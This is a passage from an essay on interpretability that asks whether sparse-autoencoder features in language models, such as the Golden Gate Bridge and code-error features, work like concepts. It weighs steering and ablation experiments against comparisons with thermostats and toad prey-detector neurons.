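
A researcher chooses a threshold for her own purposes. The model's later layers receive the whole state, where a strong activation has more effect than a weak one. This supports giving strong activations more weight, as Templeton and colleagues do. But a reader who replied to the blog post pointed out that removing weak activations also makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, so they are not just noise.

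Specificity also depends on what the model is reading. In a San Francisco guidebook where one token in 100 mentions the bridge, about 90 per cent of the example feature's firings would be correct without any threshold, even though the model is unchanged. The frog's fibre is similarly more specific in a pond, where few small, dark, moving objects are disks on magnets.

### Coffee, coffins and cameras

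The tests on Claude 3 Sonnet used features that Anthropic had selected, in a model that outsiders could not examine. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the results on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that Meta has made public. They used 32 ready-made autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. Another language model had already named the features based on the texts that activated them.

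One feature in layer 18, named "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as Anthropic's work would suggest. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English, German and Japanese, whatever the surrounding words. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, and the feature's activation rose with each level. It did not fire on some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". Turning the feature up led the model to name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

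Other features also fired on text that their names did not describe. A feature in layer 29 named "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", so it responded to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". A feature named after Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, named "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but it fired just as readily on text about a photographer adjusting the camera to get the right exposure.

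A feature supposedly for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Context also affected a feature for coffee's origins and effects, but in a way that fit its label. It fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A feature named after climate change fired on more than 96 per cent of all tokens, so the fact that it fires reveals very little about the subject, although how strongly it fires might still vary with the subject.

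Names were also a poor guide to how features differed. Layer 18 had five features for coffee, with names that mentioned café culture, cultural significance or wine. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each name, such as "Pinot Noir" for the wine and coffee feature, and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the names were accurate, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own terms, but overall they did not. Three features in different layers were all named "references to coffee" but fired differently on the same text.

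The effects of steering often matched what a feature fired on rather than its name. When Ronge and colleagues turned down the "coff" feature and had the model continue a sentence about what five people lowered at a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Turning down the exposure feature removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography. Some results matched neither the name nor the firing. Turning a tennis feature up slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only when they turned the feature up further.

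Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples and do not estimate how common they are. Their autoencoders were much smaller than Anthropic's largest, which may have left them with cruder features. Even so, the cases show that a feature named for one thing can detect another. The "coff" feature may detect those four letters very well. Calling it a concept of coffee would be a mistake even if detectors such as thermostats had concepts, because the feature does not pick out coffee.

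### Features in untrained networks

If learned use turns a detector into a representation, a network that has learned nothing should have no features of interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for features in such networks. They took the Pythia models, public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on both the randomized and the original models.

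Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, wrote a description of each sampled feature. To score the description, the model used it to judge whether marked tokens in a set of texts had activated the feature. Features from scrambled networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that represented each token with new random numbers every time it appeared.

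In an ordinary network, trained or not, the word "bridge" always enters as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble the list in the same way every time, so "bridge" still leaves a recognisable trace. The control suggests that autoencoders pick up this trace. Heap and colleagues tested toy models in which random networks preserved or even sharpened such structure in their inputs, but they do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

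If an easily described feature is about as likely to turn up in a random network as in a trained one, finding one is little evidence that the network has learned anything. Such a feature in a random network has less claim to a function than the thermostat's strip, which an engineer connected to the furnace because of what it detects. The network's later weights are random too, so nothing downstream has adapted to the feature. By Dretske's standard, or Coelho Mollo and Millière's, the feature has no function and cannot misrepresent anything.

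This doesn't show that features from trained models are equally empty, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say it doesn't. They found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the scrambled networks, features at every layer tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract than a word.

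The bridge feature's response to Greek sentences and photographs is therefore better evidence of learning than its response to the English name. Random weights could preserve a trace of an English phrase, but there is no reason to expect them to map a Greek phrase or a picture to the same direction as the English one. Allen and Hauser's requirement that an animal draw on different kinds of perception calls for similar evidence, though they also wanted the animal to use the information in different situations.

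### The bridge, talk of the bridge, or San Francisco

Even a complete record of when a feature fires might not settle what it represents. Philosophers have debated this problem using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond, nearly every small dark thing that moves like an insect is food, so Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection cannot determine whether the state that makes the frog snap means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at small dark moving things eats just as many flies as one that snaps at flies, so both descriptions explain its ancestors' success equally well.

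Millikan thinks natural selection does determine what the firing represents, and that it represents food. Neander prefers "small, dark and moving", partly because biologists mention those properties when they explain how the animal's visual system picks out its prey. They all agree about when the fibre fires, but disagree about which of its firings are mistakes.

It is similarly unclear whether the bridge feature's weak activations at other landmarks are mistakes. They are mistakes, or at least signs of uncertainty, if the feature stands for the bridge, but they are correct if it stands for a cluster of San Francisco topics. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with directions close to that of the bridge feature. This is some evidence that the feature stands for the bridge, since it isn't obviously needed to cover those other landmarks.

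The closeness of the feature directions may also explain the weak activations. Suppose the Alcatraz and bridge directions both have length one and a dot product of 0.4, and the autoencoder reads and writes each feature along the same direction. A text that puts the model's state five units along the Alcatraz direction then also puts it 5 × 0.4 = 2 units along the bridge direction. The bridge feature would fire weakly unless its offset cancelled this out, even if the text had nothing to do with the bridge. Together with the scores for the strongest activations, this favours the view that the feature tracks the bridge rather than the cluster, though not decisively.

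The bridge may also have more than one feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose tense, voice, sentiment and subject area they controlled, then checked how autoencoders represented these properties. Most features tracked only one of them, but each property was spread over many features. A classifier for a given property kept improving noticeably until it could use at least ten features. Tense and sentiment are much broader than a single landmark, and the models were small, so the bridge may need fewer. But if several features represent the bridge, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a misleading name for any one of them, even if it never fires for anything else.

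It is harder to tell whether the feature tracks the Golden Gate Bridge or representations of it. Anthropic's 2024 announcement *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as the concept of the bridge but also says that it activates on "a mention (or a picture)" of it. One of the passages that activate the feature most strongly is about a different structure, which people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature fires on the comparison, so the bridge does not have to be the main subject of the text. The feature's response to pictures shows that it isn't tied to the bridge's name, but a picture is still only a depiction of the bridge.

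Fodor's problem is worse for a language model than for a frog. An experimenter can show a frog a dark disk that is not food, but nobody can give a language model the bridge without words or images that refer to it. Firing alone therefore can't show whether the feature stands for the bridge or for references to it. Any difference would have to appear in how the rest of the model uses the feature. If the feature stands for the bridge, it should help the model work out which way a driver leaving San Francisco on it would be heading, and not just make the model more likely to write phrases that usually accompany the bridge's name.

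## What steering a feature shows

Steering is the most direct way to find out how the rest of a model responds to a feature. The best-known example uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and appeared both as an experiment in a research paper and as a chatbot that anyone could use for a day.

### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues put questions to Claude 3 Sonnet in its usual chat format. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answers that it has none because it is an artificial intelligence. When the researchers clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Its answer, as Beckmann and Queloz quote it, opened with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and then mentioned the orange colour, the towers and the suspension cables. The researchers also clamped a transit infrastructure feature, which fires on trains,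 ferries, tunnels and bridges, to five times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

Later the same week, in May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of the model, Golden Gate Claude, on its website for 24 hours. It brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, even when the bridge had little to do with them. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. Anthropic said it had changed only the model's internal activity, without giving it hidden instructions to play a bridge or training it on extra text. Anthropic picked these examples, and its announcement does not give the strength of the clamping, so the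 experiment in the paper is better evidence.

Templeton and colleagues had named the feature by looking only at what made it fire. They then forced it on in conversations where it had been inactive, and the effect fitted the name, even though the autoencoder's training text had not included conversations in this format. They considered this "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched the way the model uses its features.

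The prediction could have failed, as a comparison with a simpler method shows. For a few subjects, the researchers also found directions by subtracting the model's state on examples without a property from its state on examples with it. Adding these directions to the model mostly did not change its behaviour in the expected way, even where steering with a feature had worked. The researchers used only a few examples, so better directions of this kind may exist. Still, a direction that separates some texts on a subject from others does not necessarily control what the model writes about that subject.

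Steering is therefore good evidence against the view that the bridge feature is a mere correlate with no effect on the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is "a causal lever" that the model exploits. The experiment supports the claim that the feature is a lever better than the claim that the model exploits it, because the researchers changed the feature's activation themselves. Ablation can test how much the model relies on the feature when nobody is steering it.

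There is also some reason to expect a feature's effect to match what it fires on. A language model takes in and produces text, and a passage that mentions the bridge usually goes on to say more about it. If a feature fires on mentions of the bridge and helps to predict the next words, forcing it on should produce talk of the bridge, even if the feature is a mere detector that training has connected to the output.

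### Hair dryers and electrodes

Suppose someone has watched a thermostat's strip in many rooms, noticed that it bends one way in warmth and the other way in cold, and labeled it accordingly. She knows that the strip controls the furnace, so she guesses that warming it with a hair dryer in a cold house will keep the furnace off. She is right, and bending the strip by hand would have the same result. The effect on the furnace fits her label, although the house is not warm.

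Experiments on toads provide a closer parallel. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert summarises work that his group of German neurobiologists began in the early 1960s. The group moved black strips past common toads against a white background. The toads turned towards a strip and snapped when it moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but did not treat the same strip as prey when it moved at right angles to its length.

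The group then looked for cells with the same preference and found them in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes. In toads that were moving freely, a cell's firing rose steeply just before the toad turned towards a wormlike strip. When the strip moved broadside on, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed motionless. Ewert is willing to call these cells prey detectors, although they also respond to some other things.

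When the experimenters stimulated a small spot in the layer of the tectum that contains these cells, the toad behaved as if it had seen prey. The tectum forms a map of the visual field, and the toad snapped if the spot corresponded to the area within snapping range and turned if it corresponded to another area. In a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, many cells respond to large objects, and stimulation there made the toad act as if it were avoiding or fleeing a threat. *Gestalt Perception in the Common Toad*, a German film from 1980, covers both results.

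The current did not simply excite the toad. When the experimenters stimulated the striatum, a region of the forebrain, with no prey in view, the toad did not try to catch anything. When prey was in view, the same stimulation made an inattentive toad respond to it.

An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, so it is cruder than clamping. Experiments on zebrafish larvae target cells more precisely. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes fish with a light-sensitive protein in part of the tectum. Shining light on that region makes them turn their eyes inwards and make the sharp turns that begin a hunt. In sighted fish, some of the protein was also where nerve fibres from the eye end, so the light might have triggered hunting by imitating a signal from the eye. The researchers therefore bred blind fish without those fibres, and light on the tectum still triggered hunting.

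Ewert's group had reasoned much as Templeton and colleagues did. They identified cells by what made them fire, stimulated the region when the usual trigger was absent, and saw behaviour that fitted the label. Few people would conclude that a toad has a concept of prey. If the toad has no such concept, behaviour that fits the label is about as likely to come from a detector as from a concept, so we can't use it to tell the two apart.

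### Whether the bridge is more than a topic

A defender of features can reply that the toad always does much the same thing. Ewert's *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987) lists its prey-catching actions as orienting, approaching, fixating and snapping, all of which serve to get food into its mouth. The bridge, by contrast, turned up in financial advice, in a love story and in a self-description. When asked about spending ten dollars, the model picked out the toll, a fact about the bridge that has to do with money.

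Toads are a little less rigid than this reply suggests. During the mating season it takes much more to make them hunt. Ewert's group also found that toads fed by hand became less selective about what they treated as prey, and lost what they had learned when the experimenters inactivated part of the forebrain. But mood and experience affect only whether toads try to catch something. Toads do not use the same signal to compare two worms or to avoid places where worms are scarce.

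The variety in Golden Gate Claude's answers is therefore a real difference, and varied use is one of the signs of a concept that Allen and Hauser suggested. But it is unclear how much of the variety is due to the feature, because Claude could already write love stories and give advice about almost anything. The feature may have supplied the same topic every time while the rest of the model did everything else. Similarly, a photographer who puts an orange filter on her lens gets orange portraits, street scenes and still lifes, but their variety comes from what she points the camera at. The toll example is the best evidence against this comparison, since a filter can't pick out the part of a scene that matters for a particular purpose.

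The steered model's most famous answer, that it was a bridge, is weaker evidence than the toll. People who have the concept of a bridge know that bridges do not answer questions, and on Brandom's account grasping a concept includes grasping what it excludes. Beckmann and Queloz connect the answer with the requirement that a concept can be misapplied, but the researchers caused this error. A toad that snaps because of an electrode has not misjudged anything it saw, and it is similarly doubtful that the model misjudged what it was. The answer also does not show that the model lacks the concept. The researchers had pushed the model into a very unusual state, and people with a high fever may believe absurd things about objects they understand.

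### Raising the odds of a word

A sceptic can explain the answers more simply. Perhaps steering only makes words connected with the bridge more likely. The feature would then do the same thing in the advice, the story and the self-description, much as the toad's cells always promote catching, so these would not be different uses of it.

The last step of a language model gives every word or part of a word, w, a score z_w. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

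p_w = e^(z_w) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

The odds of a word w are the probability that w comes next divided by the probability that another word does. The softmax formula gives these odds as e^(z_w) divided by the sum of e^(z_v) over every other word v, where z_w and z_v are the words' scores. If steering adds a to the score of w and leaves the other scores unchanged, it multiplies the odds of w by e^a.

Adding 3 to a word's log-odds multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. A word with a probability of 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, so its new odds are about 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. Adding 6 multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises the same word's probability to about 80 per cent.

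It is easy to see how a feature could have this effect. Each layer adds its results to the model's state instead of replacing it, so part of whatever researchers add in the middle layer can travel straight to the output. There, the model multiplies the state by a list of weights u_w for each word. Clamping a feature at v adds (v − f)d to the state, where f is its previous activation and d its direction. The direct effect on the word's score is therefore

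(v − f)(d · u_w)

In the toy model from the beginning, clamping furriness to 10 added 7.7 units along the furriness direction. If d · u_w is 0.39 for the word "fur", the score of "fur" rises by 7.7 × 0.39, or about 3, whatever the sentence is about. This calculation leaves out a rescaling that real models perform before computing the scores.

Small increases in probability add up over a whole answer. Suppose an answer has twenty places where the word "Golden" could come next, each independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 17 per cent at each place, it is about 98 per cent. Once the model has written "Golden", "Gate Bridge" is a likely continuation. These words become part of the model's input, so it continues about the bridge as it would if a user had mentioned it. A push at "I am the" could be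 enough to produce a fluent description of towers and cables. Even the toll might arise in this way, because "toll" is a likely word in a passage that already contains "$10" and "Golden Gate Bridge".

The published answers do not rule out this explanation. The alternative is that later layers use the feature as information about the topic and compute what follows from it. Yes-or-no questions could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that steering adds a fixed amount b₁ to the score of "yes" and b₂ to the score of "no". The odds of "yes" against "no" are then multiplied by e^(b₁ − b₂) for every question. Researchers could ask the steered model whether it is more than a kilometre long and whether it would fit through a doorway. If the later layers use knowledge of the bridge, steering should make "yes" more likely for the first question and less likely for the second, whereas fixed additions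 could not shift the odds in opposite directions. With a feature for violins, both effects should be reversed.

Steering raises "yes" for one question and "no" for the other. A sceptic might say this happens because the context determines which words are related to the bridge, but the model would still have to use facts about the bridge's size to choose the right word for each question. The sceptic's explanation is therefore not an alternative to the view that the model uses such knowledge.

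Another experiment would imitate steering without clamping the feature. Researchers could measure how much steering raises each word's score on average, switch the steering off, and add the same amounts to the scores directly. If the output still contained the claim to be a bridge and still mentioned the toll, promoting words would be enough to explain those results. Researchers could also keep the feature clamped through the later layers, then subtract the added direction just before the output. This would remove the feature's direct effect on the scores and leave only its effect through the later layers.

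One published result is difficult to explain by word promotion. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" if the program defines "bar" as a function that adds, or as one that only calls another function that adds, but not if "bar" multiplies. When the researchers clamped this feature on in code that involved no addition, the model behaved as if someone had asked it to add. Because the answer to an addition depends on the numbers, the model could not produce it through a fixed set of increases to the scores of words such as "plus" and "sum", or of any other words. The experiment covers a single feature, and the researchers did not present it as a test of word promotion, but it suggests that later layers can use a feature to choose which calculation to perform.

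### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues examined another programming feature in more detail. They began with a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on typing errors in English prose. It fired on code that divided by zero and on code that gave a function invalid input, so it detected more than misspellings. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

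The researchers recognised that these tests showed only what the feature responds to, so they steered it. When they gave the model code without a bug and clamped the feature to a large positive value, the model invented an error message. They then gave it code with a bug and clamped the feature to a large negative value, and the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. In a further trial, they kept the feature strongly negative and ended the prompt with three angle brackets, which Python displays when it is ready for a new line. The model then rewrote the code without the bug. This rewriting depended on details of the prompt, but the researchers thought that the fact it happened at all pointed to "a deep connection" between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

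Word promotion can explain the invented message. Python's error messages begin with a few standard words. If steering makes those words likely enough to appear, the model can complete the message in the usual style.

Suppressing words may also be enough to explain the prediction of bug-free output, although this result looks more impressive because the model had to produce the right answer and not just talk about errors. Suppose a faulty function should add 2 and 3. Without steering, the model might give a probability of 90 per cent to the start of an error message, 6 per cent to "5" and 4 per cent to everything else. If steering lowers the score of the error message by 5, its odds fall from 9:1 to about 0.06:1, and its probability drops to about 6 per cent. The probability of "5" rises to about 57 per cent. On this account, the model had already computed both continuations, and the feature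 only affected which one it produced.

Ewert's toads also behaved as if something were absent when experimenters removed a signal. Cells in the pretectal thalamus normally hold back prey-catching. After the experimenters destroyed that region, the toads stopped fleeing and treated every moving object as prey, as if threats did not exist. The simplest explanation is that one set of cells no longer restrained another, which does not require the toads to understand threats.

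The rewritten code is the hardest of the three results to dismiss, because the model had to write something different from the faulty text it was given. But "right" is far more common than "rihgt", so a model that merely wrote the more common spelling would have made the same repair. A better test would use a bug whose correction isn't just the more common text, such as a function that subtracts when its name and comments show that it should add. Minus signs are common in code, so the model could find the correction only by taking account of the function's purpose. Researchers could also suppress the words of error messages directly, without changing the feature. If the model then failed to repair the code, the feature would have to do more than suppress those words.

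### Strength and side effects

These experiments pushed the bridge and code-error features well outside their normal range. Pushing one feature also affects others, because the features' directions are not exactly at right angles to one another.

Suppose the bridge and Alcatraz features each have a maximum of 5. Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum puts the state 50 units along its direction. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.4, as in the earlier example, the state also moves 50 × 0.4 = 20 units along the Alcatraz direction, which is four times that feature's maximum. Even a direction with a dot product of 0.1 gets 5 units, as much as a feature with a maximum of 5 would show on its clearest examples. The model's answers may then reflect many related features, so researchers can't attribute all the effects to the one they clamped.

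Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, is a more systematic study. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the strength of steering from −20 to 20 and gave the model two standard tests of knowledge, one of them medical. Between −5 and 5, its accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable. The bridge feature was not among the 29. But if the study measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum, as the earlier paper did, the model that called itself a bridge was steered well outside the range in which accuracy held up, and its general abilities may have been impaired.

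Within the safe range, many effects were as expected. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and turning up a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 per cent. Other effects were unexpected. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's score for gender bias by 10 per cent, but its score for age bias by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature changed the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by about 22 per cent, while a feature for immigration itself changed it by only about 4 per cent. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason why the contexts that activate a feature should match its effect on the output.

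Results from a test of 29 features weaken the inference from the bridge experiment. In May, labels based on when a feature fires had predicted the effects of steering a few hand-picked features. In the larger test, which measured effects numerically, such predictions were often right about the main effect but wrong about how far it would spread.

Some of the side effects do not count against the view that features work like concepts. A detector of talk about abortion that only promoted words about abortion should have little influence on a multiple-choice question about immigration. In American politics, people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, so someone who learned that a stranger held the first view might guess that he held the second. The model may have made a similar connection, and Brandom's condition requires connections between concepts. But the directions for the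 two subjects might also overlap, so that steering one would partly steer the other even if the model drew no conclusion.

In preliminary tests in the same study, the researchers tried to influence the model's answers on abortion and immigration through the wording of the prompt instead of by steering features. The side effects were about as extensive as those of steering. A prompt does not push the model's state along a chosen direction, so its side effects cannot come from overlap between that direction and others. This makes it a little more likely that the side effects of steering come from how the model relates the two subjects. For firmer evidence, researchers could remove from the anti-abortion direction whatever it shares with the immigration direction and steer with the rest. If the answers on immigration still changed, that overlap could not be the reason.

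Anthropic also pointed out that its method steers the model while it processes the user's question, not only while it writes the reply. When Golden Gate Claude processed a question about its physical form, the bridge feature was already at full strength on the word "your". Later layers may therefore have processed the question as being about the bridge, or as addressed to it. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" would then be a sensible answer to a misread question, and the feature would have affected how the model interpreted the question as well as which words it wrote. Steering only the reply would test this. If the model still mentioned the bridge often but stopped claiming to be it, the misreading would be the better explanation of the original answer.

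Anthropic also proposed multiplying the activation of features that are already active, instead of adding a fixed amount, which might keep the model closer to states that occur naturally. An experimenter could double the bridge feature's activation in a passage about San Francisco and see whether the model relies more on facts about the bridge. This would reveal more about what the feature normally does than steering a chatbot until it claims to be a bridge.

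### Catching the interference

Steering could also test for the ability Colin Allen emphasised, detecting one's own errors. Suppose researchers clamp the bridge feature to a moderate value and ask for a pasta recipe. Halfway through, the model brings up the bridge, remarks that it has nothing to do with pasta, and returns to the recipe while the feature is still clamped. Word promotion alone would make the model write more and more about the bridge, so some other process in the model would have to be counteracting that promotion.

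A steered model might correct itself in this way just by reading what it has written. A sentence about a bridge looks out of place in a recipe no matter who wrote it, and a language model can spot an irrelevant sentence in a user's text. Researchers could insert the same sentence into an unsteered model's answer and count how often that model corrects itself. If both models did so equally often, the steered one probably noticed the stray sentence rather than anything about its own internal state.

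A stricter test would be to ask the steered model, before it writes anything, whether an unrelated subject is intruding on its processing and, if so, which one. If steering only made words about the bridge more likely, that could explain why the model named the bridge, but not why it reported an intrusion. Researchers would also have to ask other questions to which the correct answer is no, in case steering makes the model more inclined to say yes. If the model passed at a steering strength that left its other abilities intact, it would be using the feature's activity for a purpose quite different from talking about bridges. Neither the thermostat nor the toad puts its signal to a second use like this. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because people often cannot tell why a subject has come into their heads, and this is no reason to doubt that they have a concept of it.

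## Whether the features that detect are the ones that act

Golden Gate Claude showed that forcing a feature far above its normal range can change what a model writes. The model might still make little use of that feature without such intervention. A critic could then argue that researchers mostly find detectors, while other parts of the network produce the behaviour. Such features would fail Yetman's condition that a representation must play a causal part in what the system does. Ablation can test this because it removes a feature that became active on its own.

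### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

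Few of these features fired strongly enough to stand out. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Strong firing therefore predicted influence on the answer poorly, though much better than chance. If 1,000 different features were active somewhere in the prompt, ten picked at random would include, on average, only 0.1 of the ten with the largest effects.

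Attribution, the quick estimate that researchers use before ablating, explains how a weak feature can matter more than a strong one. For feature i it is

fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. The list g gives the rate at which the gap between the two words' scores changes as each number in the model's state increases. Suppose a feature for the word "Fact" has an activation of 10, but moving the state along its direction hardly affects the choice between the cities, so that dᵢ · g is 0.02. Its attribution is 0.2. If the California feature has an activation of only 1.5 but a dot product of 0.8, its attribution is 1.2. Ablating it would divide the odds of "Sacramento" against "Albany" by about e^1.2, or 3.3, while ablating the "Fact" feature would divide them by only about 1.2. In the actual experiment, eight of the ten features with the largest attributions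 were also in the top ten by ablation.

This is consistent with the earlier claim that the largest activations have the most effect. A strong activation of a given feature usually does more than a weak one. But a strongly active feature does not necessarily do more than a different, weakly active one, because features' directions differ in how much they affect the answer.

The researchers also tried a sentence about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the correct ending is "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected, since the question does not depend on where the Lakers play. The model seems to rely on the California feature when a question calls for it, while a thermostat's strip cannot vary its effect in this way.

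The California feature may meet Prinz's condition that a concept can become active without its object, since the prompt never mentions California. But Bryant's name alone might activate the feature, so a fair test would compare how strongly it activates in the two prompts.

Templeton and colleagues warned that the Sacramento example was "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared the answer with other words, they sometimes found influential features that related only broadly to trivia questions or places. They suspected that these features steer the model towards naming a city and away from an empty continuation, such as repeating the question. For some other prompts, the influential features mostly concerned the words just read or about to be written. They suspected that most of the relevant steps for these prompts came before or after the middle layer. Their preliminary results suggested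 that autoencoders trained on earlier or later layers can reveal intermediate steps in other computations. The Sacramento example therefore shows that a feature can serve as an intermediate step, but not how often this happens.

### What firing leaves open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason why firing is a poor guide to what a feature does. Suppose two numbers in a model's state, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every text anyone has tried. One model computes the score of a word as 2x₁ and another computes it as 2x₂. The two models give the same outputs on all those texts, and a feature that writes only to x₁ fires at the same times in both. Ablating the feature would change the score in the first model but not in the second. Researchers could not discover this difference by studying when the feature fires and what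 the models write. They have to intervene, or calculate from the weights what an intervention would do.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the Gemma 2 9B model gave "Turkish" a 34.9 per cent probability as the completion. A statistical method had ranked features by how their activity varied with the model's answers. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3 per cent, even though the first ablation changed the model's state four times as much. The 23rd-ranked feature had been suppressing the right answer, although it was associated with the task.

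The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but they also tested four combinations of model and autoencoder. Among ablations that had any effect, calculations like attribution correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear probe, which learned how the output varied with a feature's activity, was right in only 17 to 35 per cent, which seems worse than guessing. But the probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change when the feature had fired only on earlier ones. This may account for many of its failures.

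### Input features and output features

If a feature's firing does not always match its influence on the output, some features might specialise in one or the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. It gives each feature a score for each role.

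Both scores start from a list of the twenty tokens the model would favour most if its final state were the feature's direction. These are roughly the tokens w with the largest d · u_w, the feature's direct effect on the score of w.

The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. It is the share of these sentences in which the token the feature fires on most strongly is on the list. If a feature fires most strongly on "primary" in 82 of 100 sentences, and "primary" is on its list, it scores at least 0.82.

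For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steer it strongly with the feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is this quantity with steering minus the same quantity without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens and steering lifts "hair" from 5,000th place, with almost no probability, to first place with a probability of 0.8. The output score is then about 0.8.

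Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

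One input feature, in layer 8 of the smaller model, fired on "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". An output feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With suitable steering, the model described "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

The word lists exaggerate this division between detectors at one end of the network and features that act at the other, though it resembles what a critic would predict. A feature that has just detected the word "primary" would usually help the model by promoting "school" rather than "primary" again, because few sentences repeat a word immediately. Strong steering did promote "school", but the output score did not count this because it covers only listed words. Likewise, the hair feature must fire on something, perhaps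 on phrases like "she combed her", which do not contain the words it promotes.

The exceptions fit this explanation. One feature with high scores of both kinds had "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it made the model write about "lenses" over and over, as though it had just read "contact". This effect on behaviour matches what the feature detects, but it requires only that the model has learned which words go together.

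A high output score is not evidence of a concept either. It measures how much steering raises the probability of a few listed words, and a sceptic would explain away Golden Gate Claude as the same kind of word promotion. A nerve can reliably make a muscle contract, but nobody thinks it has a concept of the movement. If the features in late layers resemble such nerves, a critic can deny that either group of features contains concepts.

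The scores are least informative in the middle layers, which matter most to the dispute. A feature that responds to a landmark described in several languages may fire most strongly on different words each time, few of them on its list. If it helps the model work out a location or a date, it will not promote any fixed set of words. It would then score low on both measures even if it did everything a defender of features hopes for. The California feature came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and promoting the word "California" would not have helped the model answer "Sacramento".

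### Effects that depend on context

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the effects of features without using word lists. They removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. If a feature always promoted the same words, these changes would point in much the same direction. They rarely did in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B.

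How the features' effects varied depended on the task. Some features helped the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in, and their effects often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions. Other features helped it follow instructions within the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying what came after it, and their effects were mostly scattered. A copying feature has to favour "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next, so no list of words could describe its effect.

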